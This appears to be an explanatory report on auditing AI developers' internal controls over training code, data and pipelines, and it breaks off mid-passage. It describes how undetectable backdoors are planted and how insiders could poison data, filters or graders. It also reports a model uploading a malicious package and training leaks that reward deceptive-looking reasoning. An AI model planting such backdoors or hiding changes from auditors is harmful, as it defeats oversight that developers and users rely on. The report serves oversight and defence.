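# Auditing AI developers' internal controls over training code, data and pipelines

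## What an internal-control audit is and why it might be applied to AI training

An internal-control audit is an outside examination of how an organisation prevents errors and unauthorised acts. The auditor looks at permissions, approvals and records, tests whether they work, and gives an opinion. The best-known form concerns company accounts and comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Researchers and officials now propose something similar for companies that build large AI models. The auditor would examine who could change the code, data and settings that shape a model, who had to approve each change, and what the company recorded about it.

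The idea has some political support. In late September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a plan with the White House that centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that by early December the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and stands to gain from strict entry rules. Accountants have faced the same questions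 for decades, so their answers are the obvious place to start.

### How a developer trains a model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. Training software takes a stretch of text, has the model predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The software repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over trillions of fragments. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers. Next, the model attempts tasks, and a program or another model gives each attempt a grade, known as the reward signal. The software adjusts the weights to make highly graded behaviour more likely. It also periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and the developer eventually picks one to release.

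The training pipeline consists of data, code, settings, reward signals, machines, checkpoints and release steps. No one writes the model's behaviour by hand, so a person who wants to change it has to change something in the pipeline. Adding a batch of documents, editing one line of the grading program or swapping a checkpoint might be enough.

The example developer, a company invented for illustration, has 300 people who can start training runs. Its staff make 40,000 changes a year to training code and settings, about 160 every working day. All 300 people are insiders, a term that covers anyone with legitimate access to the pipeline, including AI agents. Most of the changes are routine, and some contain honest mistakes. The harder problem is whether anyone would notice one malicious change among them.

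### What an internal control is

An internal control is a rule or mechanism inside an organisation that prevents or detects an error or an unauthorised act. For example, a clerk who can both add suppliers to a company's books and release payments can invent a supplier and send the money to a private account. To prevent this, the company has one person add suppliers and another approve payments. Accountants call this separation of duties, and it is a preventive control because it blocks the theft beforehand. At the end of the month, someone else compares the company's ledger with the bank's statement. This is a detective control because it lets the company discover a theft even if the money has already gone.

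The same arrangement catches innocent errors, such as an invoice the clerk paid twice. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) lists arithmetic slips, misapplied accounting rules and fraud as sources of misstatement, and says a company's controls should address them all. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates auditors in the United States. Under its standard for auditing internal control, *AS 2201*, auditors start from the view that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error. The standard names two ways around controls: collusion, where the clerk and the approver agree to share the money, and override, where a finance director tells the approver to sign.

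### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

Sarbanes-Oxley turned these habits into legal duties. Section 302, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify in every annual and quarterly report that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, that they evaluated them within the previous 90 days, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about every significant deficiency. They must also disclose any fraud, however small, that involves managers or employees with a significant role in the controls.

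Section 404 adds a yearly assessment. Under 404(a), the annual report must state that management is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting and give management's assessment of whether those controls were effective at the end of the financial year. Under 404(b), the accounting firm that audits the accounts must "attest to, and report on" that assessment as part of the same engagement.

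Only larger companies must get the outside attestation, and the exempt group may soon grow a great deal. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed raising the threshold for its top class of company from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly held shares and exempting every company below it from 404(b), according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, wrote to the SEC that about 81% of the domestic companies in its analysis could then go without the attestation. The outsider's opinion is the part of the law that AI proposals mostly borrow, and US regulators are considering requiring it only of the largest companies.

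### What the auditor tests

The auditor judges an important control on its design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its purpose if competent people carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness is whether competent people actually carried it out that way. Suppose the example developer requires multi-party review, meaning that at least one other authorised person must approve a change to training code before it takes effect. If the software lets an author open another account and approve the change from there, the design is defective even if everyone follows the procedure. If the design is sound but a team switched the requirement off for three weeks before a launch, the control failed in operation.

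The PCAOB ranks audit methods by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are inquiry (asking staff), observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again and compares the results. Inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence that a control works.

In accounting, a material weakness is a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, in a company's controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going uncaught. "Material" means roughly large enough to matter to an investor. The equivalent in AI training is a failing that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error or unauthorised change going uncaught. An auditor who finds even one material weakness must report that the company's controls are not effective. Severity also depends on what could happen, whether or not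 it has. If all 300 people at the example developer could edit the grading program and approve their own edits, an auditor applying this test would report a material weakness even if nobody had ever done so.

General IT controls cover changes to programs, access to systems and the running of computers. They matter because other controls depend on them. For example, accounting software might refuse any payment over $10,000 without an additional approval. The auditor can test this rule by attempting such a payment and checking that the software refuses it. But a successful test proves very little if a programmer can remove the rule on Friday night and restore it on Monday, so the auditor also has to find out who can change the program. If the general controls are effective and the automated rule has not changed since its last test, the PCAOB lets the auditor rely on the rule for another year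 without repeating the test.

General IT controls play a supporting role in a financial audit, because the numbers in the accounts come from sales and purchases that software mostly just records. In a training pipeline, software produces the model, so a change to a program may be harmful in itself. An audit of training controls is therefore largely an audit of general IT controls, which matter much more here than in a financial audit.

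### An opinion on the controls and an opinion on the accounts

A large US company's audit report contains one opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's financial position and another on whether the company maintained effective internal control. The second opinion covers the process used to produce the accounts. A company may have a material weakness in that process and still produce accurate accounts, because nobody exploited the weakness or made a mistake that it would have let through.

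Under AS 2201, the auditor may not conclude that a control works because the accounts are free of error, and must test the control itself. The PCAOB also requires the auditor to test the figures in the accounts directly, however good the controls are, and its standard does not allow an audit of the controls without an audit of the accounts.

That last rule is awkward for AI, because people look to the training process largely out of doubt that anyone can examine the finished model well enough.

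### Why testing the finished model may not be enough

The strongest reason for that doubt is mathematical. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that approves or refuses loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back, but it cannot tell whether the firm has kept a secret key for altering an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier always approves it.

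A dishonest training procedure can produce a model with a backdoor and give the trainer a secret key to it. The backdoor is "undetectable", in the exact sense used here, if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell such models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. Theorists usually treat polynomial time as the limit of feasible computation. What can be proved depends on how much the tester sees.

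With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. For this case, the theorem covers any procedure for training a classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model and treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the output; otherwise the original model does. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the doctored model differs from the honest one, and a billion extra test cases would not make that feasible. Seeing some of the trainer's triggered inputs does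 not help anyone make new ones.

With white-box access the tester reads every weight and has the training data too. Here the main proof covers much narrower ground, a network with a single hidden layer that uses a method called random Fourier features. The network computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π( ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ ) ) )

where x is the input, the gᵢ are random vectors, the bᵢ are random shifts, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer runs this algorithm faithfully on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing the gᵢ. They look like ordinary Gaussian noise but carry a periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input moves every cosine by about half a period. Each cosine then changes sign, the sum changes sign, and a refusal becomes an approval. Telling the doctored vectors from honest noise would require an efficient solution to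 lattice problems, whose presumed difficulty also underlies much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers.

Both theorems concern classifiers, which are far simpler than language models. The signature construction is general enough that something similar seems plausible in a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that such a backdoor can survive further gradient descent. But they do not try to hide the signature checker, so an inspector with access to the weights might find it. The white-box proof does not cover language models. Practical networks start from random weights that then change through long training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the initial randomness could survive that. They call the result a proof of concept. No one has proved that a method for finding every backdoor in a large language model is impossible. Because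 of the signature theorem, though, passing a great many behavioural tests does not show that a model has no backdoor.

The practical evidence on language models is not encouraging. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a multi-year programme to find backdoors in finished models, run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Statistical analysis of the weights was quick and worked best on small models, while a slower method that works backwards to reconstruct the trigger held up better as models grew. For large language models, however, the paper describes the traditional methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible. Nobody can yet remove a known backdoor from such a model and be sure that nothing remains. Behavioural tests have also missed a secret loyalty, meaning hidden behaviour that advances the interests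 of a particular person or organisation.

The programme also found that models sometimes pick up trigger-like flaws by accident, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass, which makes it harder to tell a faulty model from a sabotaged one. Records of who changed what might help to separate the two. IARPA's teams deliberately worked without such records and studied only finished models, because organisations that acquire a model often cannot see how someone else trained it. An auditor inside the developer can see how the model was trained.

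### From proof to paperwork

Goldwasser and colleagues also seek a remedy in the training process. When the training algorithm is standard, a trainer could give the customer a mathematical proof that it ran the algorithm correctly, which the customer could check with little computation. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also suits a trainer who only rents out computing power, but fits badly when the trainer supplies the expertise, as an AI developer does when it decides what the right algorithm is.

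An internal-control audit is a cheaper but weaker substitute for proof that the computation was correct. It provides only evidence that one person could not easily have altered the computation unnoticed. In the white-box construction, the trainer used the right code and data, so an auditor who checked only those would have passed a backdoored model. An audit therefore also needs to cover the source of the random numbers.

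In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion without relying on cryptography. They argue that risk comes from how software, hardware and company governance interact, so an auditor who examines one model in isolation can easily misjudge the whole. They want auditors to see training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. They concede that auditors cannot yet reach the level of assurance needed to rule out serious deception by the company itself.

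Part of the difficulty is an important difference from accounting, where auditors can check a company's books against outside evidence. They can confirm a balance with the bank or count the boxes in a warehouse. If such a check turns up a serious error that the controls would have missed, the PCAOB treats the error as an indicator of a material weakness. Broken financial controls therefore tend to produce errors that auditors have a regular way of finding.

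No outside party can confirm that a model is what it should be, as a bank can confirm a company's balance. The auditor can compare the released file with the one that the approved run produced, or check a cloud provider's invoices against the logged hours of computation, but neither check shows what the model was meant to do in every situation it will meet. The developer may have written a description of the intended behaviour, but that comes from the company being audited, and countless different sets of weights would fit it, including some with backdoors. Testing a model against the description should still catch plenty of honest errors, since a grading program that rewards wrong answers will usually produce a visibly worse model. It would not catch a backdoor that an insider designed to stay inactive during tests. If someone at the example developer had planted one last March, the finished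 model might look entirely normal, and the pipeline records would give the auditor the best chance of finding it.

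## Deciding what the auditor will give an opinion on

Before the audit starts, the auditor and the developer have to agree on what the opinion will be about. "The company controls its training pipeline well" is too vague to test. Accountants start from a specific claim by management, then settle which written criteria to judge it against, which dates it covers, what the auditor may see and who will read the report. A developer could make a good report much more likely without improving its controls, by choosing a narrow claim and a month when little happened.

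### The claim and the criteria

The company makes the claim and the auditor tests it, because an auditor who also wrote the claim would be checking its own work. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the claim is management's yearly assessment of the company's financial controls. For a training pipeline, the natural person to sign is an executive with authority over research, data and security. If the head of security signs alone, the claim will probably cover only that department and may leave out the team that assembles the training data.

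The claim also has to list the models it covers, because a developer keeps many at once, including old checkpoints, versions for particular customers and research models that only staff can use. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor correctly reports that the company controls its best-known system well but misses a worse risk in another. They describe a similar mistake in security audits. A company may guard its public service carefully while leaving its training machines and internal code comparatively exposed, and an auditor who looks only at the public service will overrate the company's security.

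Criteria are a published description of good controls. For company accounts, the most widely used criteria are a 2013 framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), according to KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025). The framework covers general management practices, such as whether a company assesses its risks, assigns responsibility and follows up on failures. It does not specify who should approve a change to a reward signal.

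No set of criteria has that standing for AI training, so an auditor would have to assemble one from catalogues meant for ordinary computer systems. Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, includes separation of duties, limits on who may change a system and, optionally, approval of changes by two people. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the Trust Services Criteria, one of which is that a company authorises, tests and approves changes to its infrastructure, data and software. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI systems, but it deals mostly with policies, responsibilities and risk assessments.

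Together these cover much of the subject, but a developer could probably satisfy most of them by recording who uploaded a dataset, without anyone reading what was in it. The developer can fill such gaps with a standard of its own, but the reader then has to judge the standard as well as the result. Loose wording is a sign of a weak standard. An auditor could find a breach of "a second engineer approves every change before any training run uses it", but not of "the company reviews changes to training code as appropriate".

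### One date or a whole period

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on the controls at a company that runs systems or holds data for others, such as a cloud provider. The auditor usually measures the controls against the Trust Services Criteria. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company described its controls fairly and designed them suitably as of one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the tests and their results.

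Suppose the example developer orders a Type 1 report dated 30 June. The auditor confirms that the software on that day blocks any change to training code that a second person hasn't approved. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor would take a sample of the roughly 20,000 changes staff made in those months and check that each sampled change had been approved. If a team had switched the requirement off for three weeks in March, the Type 2 auditor would have a fair chance of finding out. The Type 1 auditor would almost certainly miss it, and the report could still be accurate because it covers only 30 June.

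A Type 1 report is still a sensible first step for a company that has just built its controls and has no history to test. But customers who see "SOC 2" may not ask which type it is. Even a Type 2 report goes out of date once its period ends, which is a bigger problem when systems change weekly. Desai points to a recent offering from the AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The offering combines SOC 2 examinations with quarterly technical tests of the agents.

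The calendar year is probably the wrong period for a training pipeline. A financial auditor gives an opinion on controls as they stood at the end of the year. If a company replaces a bad control in September and the new one has run long enough to test, the PCAOB does not require the auditor to test the old one for that opinion. This is reasonable for accounts, partly because the auditor also checks the year's figures directly. The same approach would be a mistake for AI training, because a backdoor planted in March is still in the weights in December, even if the controls have since improved.

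The audit period should therefore run from the first selection of training data to the model's release. Even that may be too short, because developers often start a new model from an old checkpoint, and a change someone made to the old model can carry over. The auditor then has to extend the period backwards, rely on an earlier audit of the old model, or state that the opinion does not cover the old checkpoint.

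### A claim for the example developer

With those choices made, the example developer's management might sign the following:

> Between 1 February and 30 November 2026, from the first selection of data for Model A to its release, our controls gave reasonable assurance that no person or AI agent acting alone could change the code, data, settings, reward signals, random numbers or checkpoints behind Model A without approval from a second authorised person. They also gave reasonable assurance that we would discover any unapproved change before anyone used the model. We assessed these controls against the attached criteria.

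"Reasonable assurance" is the accountants' term for high confidence short of certainty. "Acting alone" excludes cases where two engineers agree to approve each other's sabotage, and arguably cases where an executive orders a subordinate to approve something. To claim more, the developer would need controls that still work when people collude or executives override them. The approver has to be a person because two copies of the same AI agent would hardly be independent of each other. The deadline is first use because staff often use a new model inside the company, perhaps to write code for the next one, well before customers see it.

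The claim does not cover whether Model A is safe or whether the approved changes were wise. An auditor could confirm the whole claim even if a careful team had followed procedure and still trained the model badly.

A developer might prefer to sign a statement that sounds similar but covers far less, such as "the company has policies requiring review of changes to production training code". A company can have policies that nobody follows. "Production" leaves out experimental code, which researchers may later copy into the main run, and "code" leaves out data, settings and checkpoints.

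### What "material" means when no money is at stake

The accounting definition of a material weakness carries over with few changes:

A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, in controls over the training pipeline that creates a reasonable possibility that an error or unauthorised change will materially alter a model's behaviour and not be caught before anyone uses the model.

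The difficult word is "materially". Accountants use judgment to decide what is material, but they often start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of a company's profit before tax, and then adjust for circumstances. A small misstatement can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a crime. Errors in accounts are all measured in money, so an auditor can add them up and compare the total with a threshold. It is also fairly clear that the decisions at issue are those of investors.

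There is no common unit for measuring how much a change to a training pipeline matters. Suppose an engineer at the example developer mistypes a setting and wastes $2 million of computing time on a run that the company throws away. Another engineer edits one line of the grading program so that the model earns high grades for concealing its mistakes. The second change is more serious, but it costs nothing, and a measure based on money or on the number of lines changed would rank it below the first. A business customer, a hospital patient and a foreign government might also each care about different changes to the same model.

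One substitute is a harm threshold that legislators have already chosen. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An auditor could call a weakness material if it might let through a change that contributes to such an incident. But a secret loyalty that steered customers towards one supplier, or voters towards one candidate, might never come near that threshold, even though most people would want to know about it.

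Another option is to define materiality by reach, so that any route by which one person could alter a covered model's weights unnoticed would be material, whatever the size of the change. This seems better suited to sabotage, because nobody can say in advance how small a harmful change might be. It is also strict enough that many developers would probably have to report material weaknesses in their first years, and some would press their auditors for a softer definition. Whichever definition they choose, the developer and the auditor should write it down before testing starts, when neither knows which failures it will cover.

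### Who now asks for outside audits

Two American texts now call for outsiders to audit AI developers, and neither clearly extends to training code or data. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a plan that six companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted that nobody announced a way to enforce it. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

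The Accord has four layers. The company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. The wording of the internal controls therefore determines what everyone else checks. As quoted in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the controls are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment" in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to stop models from hacking into systems. These controls all monitor the model, so a company could comply in full without recording which staff changed the training code.

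Under the Accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". This is a test of operating effectiveness, judged against the company's own intentions. The quoted wording does not require the auditor to assess whether the controls are well designed. If the example developer intended to review changes to training code only once a year, and did so, the controls would be operating as intended.

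The deadlines make this worse. Stan reported that each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. It has until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. So a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply, and it writes those standards itself. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. However, an auditor hired before the roadmap is written might persuade the company to include controls over training code and data.

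The Illinois law has more force. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It requires developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This duty applies to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable ones, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that those processes work in practice.

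The scope of a compliance audit depends on the rules the company must follow. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the Illinois bill, lists the subjects that a developer's published safety framework must address: assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations, and the risks of using models inside the company. The list doesn't include training code or data, and cybersecurity is the closest subject. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the Illinois law closely tracks California's requirements. In California's SB 53, the cybersecurity duty includes protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by people inside or outside the company.

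An Illinois auditor may therefore have good reason to ask who can overwrite a file of weights. But a saboteur could also change the weights by slipping documents into the data for an authorised training run, and a rule about securing weights probably does not cover this. If a developer described its data and code controls in its own framework, the auditor could test them, which also gives a cautious developer a reason to leave them out.

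California's law and New York's RAISE Act follow the same template but don't require an outside audit. Developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the public mostly has to take the frameworks on trust. This may change slightly, since California is still deciding how to implement its law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to affect AI governance well beyond California.

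The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, relies more on internal checks. Signatories assign someone to assure the board, or a similar body, that the company's risk processes are adequate. The obvious candidates are internal auditors, employees who check other departments and ideally report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. They could focus on the models' dangerous abilities, on company governance, or on systems, including access controls, logging and the protection of weights. Only a focus on systems would have them examine much of the training pipeline.

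Internal auditors have a large practical advantage over outside auditors because they already know the code and can test all year. An outside auditor will sample a small part of the example developer's 40,000 yearly changes. Accounting standards let outside auditors use internal auditors' work to the extent that the internal team is competent and objective. If the people who run the controls also check them, the outside auditor should give their results very little weight.

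### How much the auditor sees

In accounting, an auditor may have to decline to give an opinion if management withholds important evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow the established practice of accounting and similar fields, and to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. They also describe ways to make it easier for companies to grant access, such as having auditors work on the company's premises, on monitored devices and under confidentiality agreements.

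The access an auditor needs depends on how far it trusts the company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), ranging from heavy reliance on the company's statements at the lowest level to almost none at the highest. They present their cost figures as rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees of training | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
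| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The company's statements about its training processes | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, parts of the training data, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Detailed logs, training data and weights, with authority to examine any process | Tampering with the monitoring systems, collusion among several parties |
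| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across all machines, backed by hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An audit of training controls can hardly begin below AAL-2, because at AAL-1 the auditor has only the company's description of the process. At AAL-3 the auditor would catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical outsider would still not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. The auditor can rule out deception by the developer only at AAL-4. In January 2026 they judged that level infeasible, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

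The levels measure protection against a dishonest company, not a dishonest employee. When one engineer is deceiving everybody, the company and the auditor both want to find out, so the company has good reason to hand over its logs. An AAL-2 audit might therefore protect against an insider better than its level suggests. But the auditor would still check only a sample of changes, and could easily miss one malicious change among 40,000.

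The terms of an auditor's access matter as well as its depth. A developer can hold the auditor to an agreed scope or let the auditor look around much as an employee would. An auditor who finds an odd approval in the code records may need to follow it into the data team's files or a manager's messages, which a scope limited to code would not allow. Employee-like access is more flexible, but in a company that separates duties properly, no ordinary employee can see everything. Access alone is also not enough to produce an opinion. Even if an auditor spent a year inside the example developer, a reader would still need to know which claim the auditor had tested and against what criteria.

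How much detail the auditor can include depends on who will read the report. A full report on training controls would list gaps that an insider might use, so the developer cannot simply publish it. Companies normally give SOC 2 reports only to customers and others who know enough to interpret them, and the AICPA has a shorter format, SOC 3, for the general public. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar split, with complete reports for boards and sometimes regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. A public summary should at least name the models, the dates, the criteria and any material weakness. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether the opinion covered the example developer's whole pipeline or only one well-controlled part.

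### Who may act as the auditor

Desai objects that the Accord leaves auditors' independence and competence undefined, and this objection applies especially to training controls. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then reports favourably on those controls. The Accord's wording does not seem to forbid this. Desai also worries about what happens when an evaluator finds a serious flaw and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. Desai's firm sells such assessments, but the conflict of interest Desai describes is real. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

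According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Illinois's law has provisions to ensure that the auditor is independent, has appropriate experience and gets access to all necessary materials. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a draft "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a system is feasible.

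Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be accredited, with different grades and specialities, and overseen by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body would be a nonprofit that could revoke accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI developers, so this proposal too comes partly from people with a stake in the market.

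Accreditation can show that an audit firm has trained people and a sound method, but not that the firm refused to give in during a particular dispute. An inspector can sometimes find that out by reopening old audit files and comparing what the auditor saw with what the auditor reported. The inspector needs legal power to demand those files, and the Accord gives nobody that power.

Auditors who are both competent and independent are also hard to find. Few people understand how a large training pipeline works, and many of them have worked for one of the developers or hope to. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, which would shrink the pool further while demand is rising. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for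 the audit, though they don't say who. For now, the company that needs a good report normally chooses and pays the auditor, as public companies still do under Sarbanes-Oxley.

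## Mapping the training pipeline and the ways a model could be changed

The example developer's management has claimed that nobody acting alone could change what went into Model A without approval. To test this, the auditor needs a list of everything that went into the model and everyone who could have altered each item. Accountants do something similar when they follow a single sale from the customer's order to the published accounts and question the staff who handle it.

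A model's training pipeline is easier to map backward, starting from the file of weights that customers use. The auditor first finds the job (one run of a program on the company's machines) that wrote the file. The job's record should list the code, settings and data it read and the checkpoint it started from. The auditor traces each of these back in the same way until every trail ends either outside the company, such as at a web page, or at a file whose origin nobody recorded. For each item, the auditor also notes who could change it, based on the system's permissions because job titles can mislead.

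AI agents belong on that list too. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems. An agent may therefore have written a change that appears under an employee's name.

### From collected data to a base model

Developers take most of the text for pre-training, the long first phase of training, from the public web and public code repositories, and buy some from suppliers. Anyone who can edit a web page can alter a little of this text, and so can suppliers and the staff who run the collection software. If the developer kept a copy of each document with its address and date, the auditor can see what was collected even after the original page has changed.

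Filters then remove spam, duplicates and dangerous material. An employee could loosen a filter or replace it with a worse one. Some filters are trained models, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that an attacker could poison their training data. Each of these filters needs its own branch on the map. The company should have a log of which version of each filter ran and how many documents it removed, though a saboteur who let a few hundred documents through would hardly change the count.

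The data mixture is usually set in a short file that specifies how much of each source the model is trained on. An engineer could raise one number in it and train the model on a small collection twenty times instead of once. The file's history shows who edited it, but not whether an engineer entered a different number when starting the job. The auditor therefore needs the settings the job actually used.

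The pre-training code controls how the weights change, and the engineers who maintain it can alter that process, the settings and the source of random numbers. Much of the code comes from outside libraries, so their maintainers can alter it too, as can anyone who gets a malicious package installed. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. A developer can record each library's exact version and hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If a job downloads the latest version each time instead, the developer may not be able to tell afterwards which code ran.

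Anyone who can write to the storage system can tamper with checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one than about crude edits to the weights, which tend to make a model measurably worse. A job can sign each checkpoint when saving it, and the next job can verify the signature before loading it. Tampering during a job is harder to detect because the weights change constantly, leaving no fixed version to compare them with. A full record of every step would help, but it would probably take up too much storage.

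### From the base model to the release

Fine-tuning data consists of examples of good behaviour, written by staff, contractors and earlier models. Anyone who can write to the dataset can add, remove or relabel examples, and the trace is the author and date of each example. Banerjee and Aarne also want a record of which model wrote each model-generated example. Research on "subliminal learning" has found that a model can pass a trait to another model built from the same base, through data that seems unrelated to the trait. The map therefore has to include earlier models as data sources.

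In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives grades. Each task comes with an environment, such as a broken program and the tools to repair it. The grader may be a reward model, which has learned to predict what people prefer. The teams that write environments and graders can change what the model learns to do. Their changes leave a record in the code history and in the stored attempts and grades.

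Mistakes here can be hard to see. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had let its reward code see the private reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. A model whose reasoning affects its grade may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for spotting bad intentions. The error occurred in office tasks, tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, and a few science environments. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's checks of environments before training on them found numerous other faults.

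Evaluation doesn't change the weights directly, but it influences which checkpoint the company releases. Someone who can edit the tests or the scores can get the wrong checkpoint approved. The auditor should look for the model's stored test answers, because a score alone is easy to overwrite.

At release, staff choose a checkpoint, add a system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before every conversation) and attach safety classifiers (separate models that block dangerous requests). The release team could swap any of these. To detect a swap, the company can compare hashes of the files it serves with hashes of the files it approved. Each classifier has its own training data and code, so it needs its own, smaller map.

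### Why the size of a change says little about its effect

Experiments on data poisoning, in which someone adds harmful examples to training data, suggest that an auditor should not ignore small changes, even with 40,000 changes a year to consider.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to see how much poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They were normally trained on about 20 tokens (fragments of words) per weight, so larger models got proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They trained each combination three times with different random numbers.

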